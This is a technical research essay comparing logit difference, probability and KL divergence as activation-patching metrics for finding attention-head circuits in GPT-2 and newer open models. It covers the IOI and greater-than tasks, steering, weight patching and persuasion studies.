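| Task | Logit difference | Probability | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
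| Python documentation | 0.0, 0.1, 0.5, 2.3, 3.0, 3.5, 3.6 | 3.0, 3.6 | 2.3, 3.0, 3.6 |
| Greater-than | 6.9, 7.10, 8.11, 9.1, 10.4 | 7.10, 8.11, 9.1 | 6.9, 7.10, 8.11, 9.1; negative: 10.7 |
| IOI, first two names replaced | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0; negative: 10.7, 11.10 | 9.9 | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 |
| IOI, second "John" replaced | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9; negative: 10.7, 11.10 | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9; negative: 10.7 | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9; negative: 10.7, 11.10 |

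Under token replacement, logit difference detects every head that probability detects, and KL divergence detects only one head that logit difference misses, 10.7 on the greater-than task. The metrics therefore differ mostly in how many heads they detect.

The two-standard-deviation rule can produce this pattern by itself. Suppose two heads out of 100 have the effects of 3 and 1 from the softmax example, and the other 98 have no effect. In log-odds the threshold is 0.67, so both heads pass. In probability the threshold is 0.053, so the weaker head fails with 0.029. Softmax inflates the stronger head's effect, which widens the spread and raises the threshold above the weaker head's effect. With a threshold of one standard deviation, both heads would pass on both metrics.

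This may be why probability found only one of the three Name Movers when the first two names were replaced, while logit difference found all three. The published tables list heads without scores, so they don't show how narrowly the other two missed the threshold. The paper does report that when the second "John" was replaced, head 11.10 scored about 1.7 standard deviations below the mean on probability and so missed the threshold. In the last row, probability differs from the other two metrics only by that head.

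The rule can't explain the factual-recall ratios, which use no threshold. It also doesn't select heads at random. If the effects of GPT-2 small's 144 heads followed a normal distribution, about seven would pass the threshold whatever their role, and logit difference did detect seven in the last row. But all seven belong to the 26-head circuit that Wang and colleagues found, which would happen about three times in a million if seven heads were drawn at random.

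A metric that detects more heads isn't necessarily better. On the greater-than task, logit difference adds head 10.4, which Zhang and Nanda don't include among the heads that earlier, more sophisticated searches had also found. Their summed-logit score for this task can rise when a head raises the logits of all two-digit numbers equally. On the Python task with Gaussian noising, logit difference detected 14 combinations of head and position, four of them negative, while probability detected only heads 3.0 and 3.6. Zhang and Nanda describe the Gaussian noising results as quite noisy, except for those from probability.

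### When the metrics measure different things

Lowering the threshold wouldn't remove every disagreement. For greater-than, the probability metric is the total probability of all valid years, so it doesn't change when a head moves probability from one valid year to another. KL divergence does change, because it compares the whole distribution with the clean run's. If head 10.7 changes which valid year the model prefers, it could be negative for KL divergence and neutral for the other two metrics. Zhang and Nanda don't test this, but a researcher could check it by plotting the head's effect on each year's logit.

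The metrics can even disagree about the sign of an effect. With Gaussian noising on the greater-than task, head 6.1 appears helpful by probability and KL divergence but harmful by logit difference. Zhang and Nanda consider the noised results on this task extremely noisy, and few of the heads found this way also appear with token replacement. Logit difference also sums logits across years, giving unlikely years as much weight as likely ones, which could change the sign. Head 6.1 is therefore worth inspecting, but these results are poor evidence of whether it helps or hurts.

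The missing Negative Name Movers are harder to explain. Only logit difference detected them when the first two names were replaced or when Gaussian noising was used. The floor described earlier probably explains why probability missed them under token replacement. KL divergence has no such floor when clean activations are patched into a corrupted run, and it did detect both heads when only the second "John" was replaced. Without the scores, it isn't clear whether these heads came close to the threshold or had little effect on the divergence.

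*What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) describes another way in which KL divergence can mislead. The study traces how a steering vector, which researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour, affects whether the model refuses a request. The ordinary KL score measures the distance from one reference run only. A connection can therefore get a high score by moving the output away from that run, even if it also moves it away from the other reference run. The study's alternative subtracts one divergence from another:

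$$D(P_1 \,\|\, P') - D(P_2 \,\|\, P')$$

Here $P_1$ and $P_2$ are the outputs of the two reference runs, and $P'$ is the output of the patched run. Writing out the logarithms gives a constant plus

$$\sum_t \big(P_2(t) - P_1(t)\big)\, z'(t)$$

where $z'(t)$ is the logit of token $t$ in the patched run. The softmax denominator drops out because $P_1$ and $P_2$ both sum to 1. The score is thus a logit difference over the whole vocabulary, in which each token's weight is the change in its probability between the two reference runs. If the runs differ only by swapping the probabilities of an answer and a foil, it is exactly proportional to the ordinary logit difference. In the steering study the two scores performed similarly, with marginal differences, and the main analysis uses the logit difference.

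### Cases where the metrics agree

On the Python task, heads 3.0 and 3.6 at the last position passed the threshold for all three metrics and both corruption methods, and they typically had the largest effects. Heimersheim and Janiak, who first traced this circuit, had already found that these two heads move the parameter's name to the output. Because these effects are so strong, the choice of metric doesn't change the main conclusion, only which supporting heads a researcher goes on to study.

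In the last row of the table, logit difference and KL divergence again agree, detecting the same seven heads with the same signs. This fits the algebra for small patches on symmetric prompts, where the KL effect in denoising is close to a rescaled logit difference.

Wu and colleagues also used KL divergence and reached the same conclusions about the stability of circuits in GPT-2 and Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. One of these conclusions is that different sentence templates for the same task activate different circuits. Two metrics could both support this finding and still select different connections, but readers can't check this because the paper doesn't show the KL results.

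Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence from Llama-3.1-8B in *Weight Patching*. They compare a base model with its instruction-tuned version on the same prompt. They copy one component's weights or activations from the tuned model into the base model and measure how far the base model moves towards the tuned one. Their main score is an internal one, which measures how closely the residual stream at a chosen layer and position aligns with a direction that represents the instruction. As a check, they also use KL divergence, which depends only on the model's output.

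On a task that asks for a response in capital letters, the two scores gave nearly identical heat maps and largely the same 20 highest-scoring heads and 200 highest-scoring neurons. This is good evidence for that model and task, but Sun and colleagues chose their six tasks partly because the extracted directions worked well on them. The scores may agree less where the internal direction predicts behaviour less well. In the same study, switching from patching activations to patching weights changed the highest-ranked components much more than switching metrics did. Patching activations mainly picked out heads and neurons in the middle layers, while patching weights picked out more neurons in early layers.

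Internal similarity isn't always a good substitute for KL divergence. *Understanding Layer Patching in Model Size Interpolation* (2026) considers how to choose which layers to swap between a smaller and a larger model. Choosing them by KL divergence worked significantly better than choosing them by the cosine similarity of the two models' last-layer activations. Cosine similarity over the whole activation counts features that may have little effect on the next token, whereas Sun and colleagues' similarity measure used a direction that recovered much of the tuned model's behaviour when added to the base model's activations.

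Perplexity is based on the average log probability of the tokens that actually come next. Choosing layers by perplexity did about as well as choosing them by KL divergence on classification tasks, but KL divergence was more consistent when the model generated text. The researchers expected the two metrics to be similar when the larger model is strong, because its predictions are then usually close to the actual text.

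### Newer and larger models

Few researchers have directly compared metrics on models larger than GPT-J. *How LLMs Are Persuaded* (2026) has some of the necessary data, although comparing metrics isn't its purpose. The study gives a model a four-option multiple-choice question, and a second version in which the user first argues for a wrong answer. The analysis includes only cases in which the model switches from the right answer to the one the user argued for. It then restores the clean output of one attention head at a time and records the change in the right answer's probability and logit.

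In each of the four models tested, the top head is the same on both measures, and so is the second, but the gap between them depends on the measure. The table shows the top head's effect divided by the second head's.

| Model | Ratio by probability | Ratio by logit |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 3.9 | 2.4 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 5.3 | 2.8 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 3.2 | 2.1 |
| Qwen3 4B | 1.3 | 1.2 |

Probability makes the leading head look more dominant in every model, as it did with the last subject token in GPT-2 XL. The effect is small in Qwen3, where the two leading heads are similarly strong.

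Further down the lists, heads rank differently by probability than by logit. In Llama 3, head 17.25 is ninth by probability and fifth by logit. Many of these differences could be noise, because the confidence intervals overlap, but at least one in OLMo 2 looks real. Restoring head 30.0 raises the right answer's probability by 4.5 percentage points and its logit by 0.20, while restoring head 30.13 raises the probability by 1.8 points and the logit by 0.30. The 95% intervals for the two heads don't overlap on either measure.

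Head 30.0 may work partly by lowering the logit of the answer that the user argued for, which would raise the right answer's probability without raising its logit by much. The logit difference between the two answers could test this because it would include both effects, but the study's table gives only the right answer's logit. The table also lists only the ten heads with the largest probability effects. It leaves out any head with a large effect on the logit but a small one on probability, so it probably understates how much the two metrics disagree.

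The task also affects which head leads. In a second benchmark, the model chooses the best of four documents, one of which contains text telling it to choose that document. By both measures, the leading head in Gemma 3 is 28.6 on this benchmark and 29.11 on the multiple-choice questions.

Some recent studies report two metrics that measure different things. *Test, then Route* (2026) examines how models follow conditional rules in a prompt. It copies the residual stream at the last token from one prompt into another and records whether the model switches between answers A and B. A switch counts only if A and B together have a probability of at least 0.30, so a patch that ruins the output distribution doesn't count as a success.

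The study also reports the normalized logit difference, which registers partial effects. The 0.30 condition applies only to the switches, so a patch that only erased information could still score 0.5 on the logit difference. Reporting both metrics makes such a patch easier to spot, because it would have a substantial logit difference score but produce no switches.

Zhang and colleagues report the probability difference alongside the logit difference for a similar reason. They warn that raw logits can mislead when neighbouring tokens in the vocabulary take up a disproportionate share of the probability.

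### How far the 2023 results apply today

Probability can't fall below zero and softmax is nonlinear in models of any size, so some of the disagreements between metrics should recur in larger models. The persuasion data are consistent with this in models from 4 to 12 billion parameters. The ratio of 4.33 applies only to GPT-2 XL, one set of factual prompts and one way of grouping layers, so it doesn't predict how much more the last subject token would matter by probability than by logit difference in a current model.

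The head lists are harder to generalize, because they can change even when the metric stays the same. In GPT-2 small, Wu and colleagues found two groups of sentence templates for subject–verb agreement whose circuits had almost no overlap. Circuits found from different samples of prompts with the same template were not identical either. Zhang and Nanda compared metrics on a single set of prompts for each task and didn't report how much the lists change from one sample to another. Part of the difference between two metrics' lists could therefore come from heads whose effects are close to a threshold and would pass or fail depending on the sample. Repeating the comparison on several samples would separate the effect of the metric from the variation between samples.

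Different lists of important connections can also reflect the same mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) used Conmy and colleagues' automated search on a task in which the model continues a repeated sequence. They varied how often the sequence's tokens occurred in the training data and extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The circuits contained different connections, but each largely worked on the inputs used to find the others. In all models except the smallest, the connections shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

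To check that their tests could detect a real difference, Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, and the tests did find separate mechanisms. The study varied the input tokens, not the metric, but the same test would work for metrics. A researcher could build one circuit from probability scores and another from logit difference scores, then evaluate both circuits on both metrics. If each does well on both, the differences between the circuits may not matter for explaining the behaviour.

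This test can miss that a circuit lacks negative components, because a circuit without the Negative Name Movers can still score well on the IOI task. Logit difference detected these components most reliably in the 2023 experiments. It found both negative heads with both corruption methods, whether the second "John" or the first two names were corrupted. No published comparison seems to have tested whether it finds negative heads as reliably in current models.
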